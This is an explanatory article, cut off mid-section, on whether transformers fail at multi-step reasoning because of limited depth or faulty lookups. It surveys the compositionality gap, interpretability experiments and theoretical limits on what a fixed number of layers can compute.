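# Do transformers fail at multi-step reasoning because of limited depth or because of one faulty lookup?

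## How a transformer answers a question that takes several steps

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Some questions require the model to combine several facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, it needs to know that John Lennon performed the song *Imagine* and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Each step in such a chain is called a hop, and the unstated answer that links the two hops, here John Lennon, is called the bridge entity.

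Models sometimes answer a two-step question incorrectly even when they can supply both facts it requires. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected such cases from six open models. For example, a model correctly completes "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but gets the combined question wrong. There are two broad explanations. One is that no single component is at fault, either because the computation is too long for the network or because small errors build up over many steps. The other is that one identifiable lookup went wrong, and repairing it would restore the correct answer.

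### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the decoder-only design that GPT-3 and many other language models share. In this design, the question and the answer both pass through one stack of layers, whereas the original transformer, built for translation, had a separate encoder for the source text.

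The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which one Llama model splits into four tokens. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the layers update that vector one after another. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. The process can be pictured as a grid with one column for each token of the question and one row for each layer.

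The running vector in a column is the residual stream at that position. Layers add to it and do not replace it, so at any height it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers below have contributed. In each layer two kinds of component do the adding:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

An attention head moves information between columns. At the position of "is", for instance, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, combines information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at "is". Causal masking prevents it from using later positions. Each layer has many heads, which work independently and in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, also called the feed-forward sublayer, then processes each column separately, so information about *Imagine* can reach "is" only through attention.

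After the top layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its output token from those scores. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one output token. If that token is "Yoko", the model appends it to the text and runs again to produce "Ono".

### One lookup, then a second that depends on it

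Researchers understand fairly well how a model retrieves a single fact, at least in older and smaller models. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Retrieval had three stages. First, early MLP sublayers added many associated attributes to the vector at the last token of the subject ("Music"), until close to half of the 50 words it ranked highest were related to the subject. Second, information about the relation ("is owned by") moved to the final position. Third, in the middle and upper layers, the final position extracted the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector. Attention heads performed this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

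Geva and colleagues tested this route by stopping the final position from attending to the subject in the middle-upper layers. The probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. They had to block several neighbouring layers together, five in GPT-J and nine in GPT-2. Even a simple lookup is therefore spread over a good part of the network's depth, so a model with 34 layers may not have room for 34 lookups in a row.

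In the two-hop question, causal masking limits where the model can first represent John Lennon. The words "spouse" and "performer" come before "Imagine", so nothing computed at their positions can depend on which song the question is about. The earliest possible place is the last token of "Imagine", once the layers there have combined the title with "performer of". The second lookup, with Lennon as its subject and "spouse" as its relation, then has to happen in layers above those that identified him, and its result has to reach "is" before the top layer. Biran and colleagues found this order in the models they examined, with the bridge entity appearing at "Imagine" in early layers and the answer appearing at "is" in later ones.

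A model can also answer correctly without identifying the bridge entity, John Lennon. If the training text mentions Yoko Ono near *Imagine* often enough, the model may associate the two directly, and a correct answer is then not evidence of two-step reasoning. Biran and colleagues therefore dropped the question whenever the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to the truncated prompt "The spouse of Imagine is".

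A transformer can work through the intermediate step of a question and use a shortcut to the answer at the same time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the internal features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed that the Texas step mattered. The example shows that two-step reasoning can happen inside one forward pass, but not how common it is, because their tracing method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

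### What has to wait and what can run side by side

A transformer runs its layers in order because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Within a layer, it can process all token positions at once, since each position needs only results from the layer before. During a forward pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer back to a lower one. Suppose the model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up his marriage, and it identifies him only at layer 20. If knowledge about the marriage is stored only in layer 8, the model can't use it for the rest of that pass, because layer 8 has already run and the later layers have different weights.

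Serial depth measures this constraint as the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define it precisely by breaking a network into a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and measuring the longest path from input to output. Many different circuits can compute the same function, so they define the network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size (polynomial in the number of the network's parameters).

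A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output needs 9 sequential steps. The first hidden layer takes 2, one to multiply and one to apply a simple threshold function. The second takes 4 because it must also add up four numbers, which takes 2 steps when the pairs are added in parallel. The output layer takes 3. For Gemma 3 4B, the upper bound is 6,036 + 10·log₂*T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens, or 6,206 at the longest input the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only ten steps to the bound, so a longer prompt adds far more parallel work but almost no depth. The bound counts arithmetic operations rather than hops, so it doesn't show how many lookups fit in one pass.

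A question can require many lookups without requiring a long chain of dependent ones. "How many of Paris, Lima, Oslo, Sydney and Nairobi are capital cities?" takes five lookups, but none needs another's result. The model can work on all five names in the same layers, each in its own column, and then count. "In what year did the capital of the birth country of the spouse of the performer of Imagine first host the Summer Olympics?" also takes five lookups: John Lennon, Yoko Ono, Japan, Tokyo, 1964. Each lookup after the first needs the previous one's result, so only this question places heavy demands on the network's depth. If each lookup failed independently one time in twenty, all five would succeed about 77% of the time for either question.

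If the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name becomes part of the input text. On the next forward pass it enters at the first layer, so the second hop can use every layer. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate steps it writes out as tokens and can read back before it answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that writing tokens is the only way for a result from a late layer to get back to an early one in a standard transformer. Each written token adds another pass to the longest possible chain of computation. For this reason, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) limits its claim that transformers cannot solve inherently serial problems to models whose number of passes stays fixed as the problem grows.

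### Reading, patching and knocking out

Researchers can't test any of the competing explanations from the model's answers alone. The evidence comes largely from three kinds of tool, and the simplest kind turns a hidden state, the vector at one cell of the grid, into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding step early, for example to the vector after layer 15, to show which token the model would output if it stopped there. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses the model to generate a description of the state. The researcher runs the original question and saves the vector at "Imagine" from some layer. A second prompt lists names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends in a placeholder, "x". The researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one, and the model continues the text. If it writes "John Lennon"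 and a description of a musician, the saved vector held enough information to identify him. The layers that run after the insertion may supply some of the detail, but they receive nothing else from the original question.

A layer may contain information that the logit lens does not detect. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B-it the Dallas question and others like it. At the city token, the logit lens detected the state only from about layer 22. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a refinement called the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the way representations change between layers. It detected the state from about layer 7.

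Patching tests whether the model uses the information that a lens can decode. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that vector was sufficient to carry the difference.

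A lens can show the bridge entity at a position the model doesn't use to work out the answer. In the Dallas question, Zahedi and colleagues could read "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the final "is". They then edited only the part of the vector that encoded the state, replacing it with another state. The model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs when they edited the city token, but in at most 8% when they edited the final token. The model therefore worked out the capital from the state encoded at the city token. The study covered only one small model and one form of question, but it is reason enough not to treat a readable "John Lennon" at some position as proof that the second hop starts there.

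Knockout removes a component's output instead of replacing it. The researcher sets the output of one attention head or MLP sublayer to zero and sees how the prediction changes. Geva and colleagues used a finer version in the blocking experiments above, zeroing only the attention weights between two chosen positions. If the prediction gets much worse, the answer depended on what was removed. A small drop is harder to interpret, because another component may carry the same information.

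### Three accounts of a wrong answer

According to the localised-lookup account, the model answers wrongly because one or a few attention heads fail at a single retrieval step. On this account, patching in the output those heads should have produced corrects the answer.

On the depth-limit account, transformers fail because the question needs more dependent steps than one forward pass can perform. Even if every attention head works normally, the model reaches its final layer before it completes the last step.

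According to the error-accumulation account, the model can perform each step, but it fails because every step carries a small chance of error. If each of a hundred steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole computation is correct only about 37% of the time.

If either the depth-limit or the error-accumulation account is right, correcting a single component would not restore most of the lost answers. Discussions often conflate the two accounts. The depth limit applies within a single forward pass and would hold even if every operation were perfectly reliable, whereas accumulated error requires a long run of fallible steps, which may extend over thousands of passes. A written chain of thought eases the depth limit by giving each hop a new pass through the layers, but it can worsen error accumulation because every extra token is another chance to make a mistake.

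## The compositionality gap: knowing both facts and missing the answer

A model that never learned who performed *Imagine* will naturally fail to name the performer's spouse. The errors that need explaining occur when the model knows both facts. To measure them, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those for which it answers all the sub-questions correctly.

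Suppose a researcher puts 1,000 two-hop questions to a model and also asks the two sub-questions of each one separately. The model gets both sub-questions right in 600 cases. Of those 600 full questions it answers 360 correctly and misses 240, so

gap = 240 / 600 = 40%

The calculation excludes the other 400 questions, even if the model answers some of them correctly, because a wrong answer there could be due to a missing fact. A model can therefore get better at two-hop questions without narrowing its gap. If a larger model knows both facts for 800 of the questions and answers 480 of those correctly, it gets 120 more right than the smaller one but still misses 320 of the 800, which is again 40%.

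In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered both sub-questions correctly for all 20 chains in a test set but only 12 of the combined questions, which is also a gap of 40%. It got 14 with a different wording of the combined questions, so some of the gap may come from phrasing. When this model and two others made mistakes, they typically answered with the bridge entity. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, they might answer "Denmark".

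### The GPT-3 results and self-ask

Press and colleagues wanted questions whose two facts were unlikely to have appeared together in the training text. Their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, contains questions about attributes of celebrities' birthplaces, such as the currency of the country where a certain singer was born. Many web pages name the singer's country and many name the country's currency, but few mention the singer and the currency together. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) later reused 6,547 of these questions, which span 14 types and have 117 countries as the possible bridge entities.

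The models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old. Larger models did better on both single facts and two-hop questions, but performance on single facts improved faster, so the gap did not shrink. Press and colleagues concluded that scale was improving the models' memory for facts more than their ability to combine them.

They then tried to recover the missing answers by changing the prompt. A chain of thought narrowed the gap, and a method they called self-ask narrowed it further. In self-ask, the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. For the *Imagine* question, it would first ask who performed the song, write "John Lennon", and then ask who John Lennon's spouse was. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), self-ask beat ordinary chain of thought by a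 few percentage points on three multi-hop benchmarks. Having a search engine answer the follow-up questions raised accuracy further, but the result then no longer depends only on the model's memory.

Self-ask shows that the model can retrieve the facts and work out which to look up first. It doesn't show why the model fails without the written steps, because writing "John Lennon" gives the second lookup a fresh pass through all the layers and also lets it start from ordinary input tokens, as it would if someone had asked about John Lennon directly.

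### Correct answers without composition

Shortcuts make the compositionality gap look smaller than it is. If a model has learned to associate *Imagine* directly with Yoko Ono, its answer counts as a success even if it never combined the two facts.

The direct remedy is to remove every question whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in the training text. This is hard to do thoroughly because, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, it is difficult to filter documents at the scale of a pretraining corpus. They conclude from earlier work that memorised answers explain much, though not all, of models' success on two-hop questions about the real world. A strict filter would also remove questions for which a model may use both a shortcut and the intermediate step, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked for the capital of the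 state containing Dallas.

Researchers therefore use stand-ins for a full search of the training data. For *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and dropped any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked in the database. They also dropped chains in which one entity's name contained the name of a later entity. This second rule removes questions such as where the maker of the Toyota Alphard has its headquarters, because the company and its home city are both called Toyota.

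Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, joined unrelated facts. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the year is 1937, and it is hard to imagine a text that links the metal to that year's laureate. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "17th US president", which is used so often to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model can treat it almost as another spelling of his name, leaving the question with only one real hop. The templates allow enough different answers that always guessing the most likely one would score below 5%.

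Even a question that passes these filters may not force a model to take two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 3B on questions that the model answered correctly. The logit lens showed the English antonym on the way to the answer when the task was to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, but it showed no sign of the director when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, a readable intermediate answer only weakly predicted accuracy (r² = 0.22).

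Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the model sometimes maps the input straight to the answer. To test this, they measured how well a single shift, applied to every example in a task, turned the input vectors into the answer vectors. The better the shift worked, the weaker the trace of an intermediate step (r² = 0.65). The logit lens can miss information, as the Dallas experiments on Gemma showed, so the model may still take an intermediate step when the lens finds no trace of one. However, they got similar results with a version of Patchscopes.

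### Teaching models facts that exist nowhere else

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing the facts. They wrote 693 chains about fictional characters, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts.

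For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, once with written steps and once with an immediate answer, so the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

The models learned the individual facts and did well on the held-out questions when they wrote out the steps, but they scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct city. It was about the same as the probability for a city taken at random from another question.

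The network may fail because it stores the two facts in the wrong order, with the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage. But if facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues tried to force the right order by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but accuracy on immediate answers did not improve.

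They also added a training signal that pushed Llama to represent the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment leaves open whether a reliable first hop would have been enough.

The result changed when only one of the two facts was new. Llama learned, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The two-hop questions, such as who created her favourite language, also required a real fact from Llama's original training. Across 17 such datasets, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions immediately. No training text could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined the facts itself. If it had combined every pair it knew, it would have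 scored about 65%, so it missed roughly two thirds of the questions for which it knew both facts.

Llama also had some success with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model can associate Russ with Showing directly when Russ, Hay and Showing appear together. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can use attention to read them from the text without retrieving either from its weights.

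Balesni and colleagues suggest that models fail because the bridge entity has two roles. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce a state that makes it output "Hay". Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to look up a birthplace starting from the word "Hay" in the input. A two-hop question requires the model to use the state from the first fact as the starting point for the second, and training on the separate facts doesn't teach it to do that. They present this explanation as speculation, and they could not explain why one naturally learned fact makes such a difference.

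### The gap in newer models

Model size does reduce the gap in more recent model families. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each: translating a word's antonym into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park is located, and giving the birth year of a book's author.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
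| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |

The improvement slowed as the models grew, and the gap was no smaller in the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama than in the 70-billion one. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering but still missed some questions whose parts they could answer. Across a wider set of 18 tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's gap ranged from 20% to 100%. How often it got both steps of a task right was uncorrelated with how often it combined them (r² = 0.00).

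Models got much better at Greenblatt's two-hop questions about unrelated facts between 2023 and the end of 2025. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompts ended with a meaningless count from 1 to 300, and without it they scored 17% and 46%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt forced it to start its answer at once and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated Gemini 3 Pro's score.

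These accuracies give the compositionality gap only if the model knew the individual facts. Greenblatt checked this for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly. It did worse than Opus 4 on the two-hop questions, so its gap was above two thirds. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the whole dataset correctly, including three- and four-hop questions.

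In October 2026, Detkov and colleagues tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using only chains in which the model had answered every single-hop question correctly. The error rate on these chains is the compositionality gap. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, a gap of 36% to 63%, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

The same models answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave the entities invented names, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. At three hops, accuracy was still at least 94%. The models could therefore follow two or three links in a single pass, at least when the links were in the prompt.

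Some two-step problems are hard even in that form. When the prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points, the models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that the model has to rule out points that are also direct neighbours. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training also fail a much simpler two-hop question, stated in seven short sentences.

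### Which explanations the gap leaves standing

A model that answers both sub-questions correctly can recall both facts when asked directly, but it may not know them reliably. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that a test should first check whether the model gives the same answer when the wording changes, and only then blame composition. The concern is reasonable, but recall would have to be very unreliable to explain the October 2026 figures on its own. To produce two-hop accuracy of 37% to 64%, each fact would have to fail about 20% to 40% of the time inside the longer question, even though the model had just answered it correctly in isolation.

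Occasional errors in recalling single facts don't explain the gap either. If Opus 4.5 had recalled each fact as reliably as it did on single-hop questions (99.7%), and its errors had been independent, it would have answered about 99.4% of the two-hop questions correctly. Something about the combined question makes at least one of the steps much harder.

The model that answers "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country could have failed in several ways. It may have identified Denmark so late that too few layers remained for the second lookup, as the depth-limit account holds. Some missed questions do behave like this. Biran and colleagues recovered their answers by copying a later internal state into an earlier layer, a method called back-patching. Or the model may have identified Denmark in time, but the attention heads that should have fetched its capital did not. It may also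 have represented Denmark in a form that let it produce the word "Denmark" but not look up facts about the country. In all three cases, the model answers both sub-questions correctly and the combined question incorrectly, so we cannot tell the failures apart from the size of the gap.

Experiments on small networks trained from scratch give some support to the idea that a model can store a fact in a form it can't use for the second hop. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston and Belrose, 2025) studied how many two-hop questions and answers transformers of different sizes could learn. The results fitted the hypothesis that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer immediately, but only once if it writes out the intermediate step. A second copy would make sense if the model could reach the first only from a word in the input.

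*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also attributes the failure to pretraining rather than a lack of capacity. Its models recalled single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance on two-hop questions at every size tested. This comparison doesn't rule out limited depth, since models that were all too shallow would also have stayed at chance. In Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), a network learned to answer two-hop questions and then partly lost the ability as training went on. The decline arose in the second hop, while the network could still recall both facts.

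The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on a large set of made-up facts, but used only some of those facts in two-hop training questions. The network could answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had already served as a second hop in training, but failed if that fact had appeared in training only on its own.

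The network completed the first hop, representing the bridge entity by layer 5. Zhang and colleagues could replace that representation with one taken from a different fact about the same entity and still get the correct answer. The failure was in the upper layers. On single-fact questions, the lower layers had already retrieved the answer, so the upper layers only learned to pass it to the output, not to start a new lookup from an internal state.

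Zhang and colleagues then continued training only the upper layers on the same single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The network became much better at the two-hop questions it had been failing, although it had no extra layers and had seen no new two-hop examples. Eight layers were therefore enough for many of these questions, and the repair involved all the upper layers rather than just one or two attention heads.

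## The case for a depth limit: what a fixed number of layers cannot compose

Eight layers were enough for many of the questions that Zhang and colleagues' network had been failing, but other questions may need more layers than a model has. The main support for the depth-limit account comes from theorems about what a transformer of a given size could compute with the best possible weights. If no choice of weights gives the right answers, more training data can't help.

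In most of these theorems, the prompt supplies the facts and the model only has to combine them. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) begin *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* with a model that answered incorrectly when asked when Frédéric Chopin's father was born, even though the prompt stated that his father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771. They treat such questions as function composition. One function, g, maps each person to their father, and another, f, maps each person to their birth date. The model has to compute f(g(x)), where x is Frédéric Chopin.

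### One layer and three players

Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can't reliably compose two functions once the functions are large enough. In their task, the prompt lists every value of g and f, followed by a question about one item x. Each function covers n items and can be any mapping, so the layer can't rely on patterns in the data.

The proof starts with a game for three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and all three know x. Xavier has to work out f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send messages to him but not to each other. Grace's message can be any length, so she can send him g(x), which is all he needs from her. The question is how many bits Faye has to send.

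Faye doesn't know g(x), so she can't send just the one value Xavier needs. Since f assigns one of n values to each of n items, there are nⁿ possible functions, and identifying one takes n log₂ n bits. With four items, there are 256 functions, so identifying one takes 8 bits. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 different messages for 256 functions, so she must send the same message for at least two of them, f and f′. These differ on some item z. If g(x) is z, Xavier can't tell whether the answer is f(z) or f′(z), and any answer he gives will be wrong for one of the two functions.

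Peng and colleagues then show that an attention layer can be run as a game of this kind. Each head's output at the position of x is a weighted average, and the weight on each position depends only on x and on the token at that position. The average therefore splits into separate sums over the tokens that describe f, those that describe g, and those in the question:

head output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

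F is a vector of d numbers and F′ is a single number. Faye can compute both from f and x and send them to Xavier. If the layer has H heads and stores each number in p bits, her message is H(d + 1)p bits long. Xavier adds Grace's terms and his own, divides, and carries out whatever processing the layer does after attention. If the layer could compose any two functions, Xavier would now have the right answer every time. But that is impossible if Faye's message is too short, so the layer must fail on some inputs whenever

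H(d + 1)p < n log n

For a layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 that stores numbers in 16 bits, Faye's message is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, and n log n exceeds this once n passes about 5,300. A prompt that defines two functions of that size contains more than 10,000 facts.

Just above the threshold, the layer may still answer most questions correctly. Let R = n log n − H(d + 1)p be the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short. Her message then leaves an average of R/n bits missing for each value of f, and because g is random, Xavier needs a random one of these values. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the error probability is at least R/(3n log n). The layer described above must therefore get at least about 4% of questions wrong at 6,000 items and 17% at 10,000. This lower bound never exceeds a third.

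The formula is close to the best possible. Faye could send all but the last R/log n values exactly. Xavier would then be wrong only when he needed a missing value, which happens at most about three times as often as the formula guarantees.

The layer fails because it sets its attention weights before it has computed g(x), so the weights at the position of x depend only on x. All of f therefore has to fit into one summary of Faye's tokens. In a second layer, the position already holds g(x) and can attend to the one fact it needs. Peng and colleagues point out that even a single lookup can have this problem. After a long list of birthplaces, the prompt might ask "where was Einstein born?" and require the answer at the last token, which doesn't yet contain the information that the question is about Einstein.

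The proof assumes that the layer stores numbers with limited precision. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a later proof that drops this assumption but, like Peng and colleagues' theorem, covers only one layer. Adding recurrent layers, which process tokens one after another, may also help. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) reports that placing them around the single attention layer lowers the best proven requirement from the order of n log n to the order of √n.

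### From one layer to many

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024), the prompt gives the model L functions to apply one after another. Each step after the first needs the result so far and one further argument from the query. A query might consist of the list "performer, spouse, birth country", for example, with *Imagine* as the starting item. At each step the model needs both the entity it has just found and the next relation on the list. In symbols, with z for the functions, w for the query's arguments and i₀ for the starting item, the model has to compute

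i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), and so on up to i_L = z_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1})

The prompt describes the functions in reverse order, with the last function first and the query at the very end. Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder-only transformer with L layers can't solve this task whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here n is the length of the prompt in tokens. The theorem was the first about multi-layer transformers not to depend on an unproven conjecture.

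The reverse order makes the task hard because the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The step-three facts come before the step-two facts, so the positions that hold them have no information about which step-three facts will matter. The positions that hold the step-two facts can attend to the step-three facts and combine the two steps in advance. But the query comes later, so each of these positions would have to store a result for every relation the query might name next. Chen and colleagues make the functions too large for these results to fit.

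Their proof again replaces the network with people who exchange messages. There is one player for each function, one for the starting item and one for the query, and each round of messages stands for one layer. In every round, each player sends everything they know to the players whose text comes earlier in the prompt. Those players reply with at most 2Hdp bits for each token the asking player holds, then forget what they were told, because a later token in a decoder can read from an earlier one but can't change it. The player with the query holds only one token and so receives very short replies.

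Chen and colleagues then extend the argument about f and f′. Round by round, they build a large collection of inputs for the earlier players that all produce the same messages to the later ones. They keep the collection large by always choosing the messages that reveal the least about those inputs. After L rounds, the query player has received identical messages for many different versions of the last function. The player can be right about all of them only if they agree on every item and relation that the earlier steps could still lead to. The collection is too large for that, so at least two versions have different answers to some question, and the query player gives the same answer for both.

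The theorem shows that one extra layer can greatly reduce the size a transformer needs. With L + 1 layers, a transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads and vectors whose length grows only as a power of log n, whereas with L layers its size has to grow as a power of n. A hybrid model can't easily make up for the missing layer by adding layers of linear attention, a variant that takes less compute than full attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a small model with L − 1 layers of full attention fails at L steps even if it has 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention between successive full ones.

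An encoder, whose positions can attend in both directions, needs only about log L layers for the same task. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the causal mask rather than from depth alone.

A one-layer transformer can solve the task with a chain of thought if it writes out L intermediate results, because each result appears after all the functions and the query, where the next step can use it. A single layer can't skip many of these steps. Peng and colleagues proved that it needs on the order of √(n/Hdp) written steps to follow a chain of about that length. *Indexing* (2026) cites a later result for hard attention, in which each head reads from exactly one position. In that setting, a one-layer model of any size needs exactly k written steps to compose k functions.

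### Transformers as shallow circuits

Other results compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input, and a total number of gates that grows only as a power of the input length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits Merrill and Sabharwal with proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers immediately. Their proof allows numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the input length. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues showed that constant precision limits the model to AC0, a smaller class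 whose circuits have no threshold gates.

A longer text makes the circuit wider but hardly deeper, whereas some problems seem to need more depth as they get longer. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times and asks which cup hides the coin. Each shuffle permutes the five cups, and the answer depends on composing all thousand permutations in order. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) uses this kind of function as an example of sequential computation.

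Nobody knows whether TC0 circuits can solve the cup problem. The problem is one of the hardest in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely expect TC0 not to contain all of NC1, but in June 2026 *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* still listed strong lower bounds for TC0 as a central open problem. Chen and colleagues avoided this obstacle by using the causal mask in their proof. A comparable theorem for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

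Peng and colleagues give another argument of this kind, based on memory. A computer can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers while storing only about log N bits for a prompt of N tokens, because it can recompute intermediate values as needed. If a standard conjecture about memory holds, that is too little memory to decide reliably whether some chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. They note that the argument applies only to chains longer than about log N steps. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, that is about 17 steps, ignoring constant factors.

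Writing out intermediate steps lifts these limits too. Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. In their experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations and similar tasks, especially in models with few layers.

### Following many hops in a few layers

A model doesn't always need one layer per hop. Suppose each item in a prompt points to an earlier item, and the task is to start at the last item and follow the pointers for k hops. The opening layers can compute where each position's pointer leads. In the next layer, each position attends to the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there, which gives it the destination two hops away. Each further layer doubles the number of hops, to four and then eight, because all positions are updated in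 parallel.

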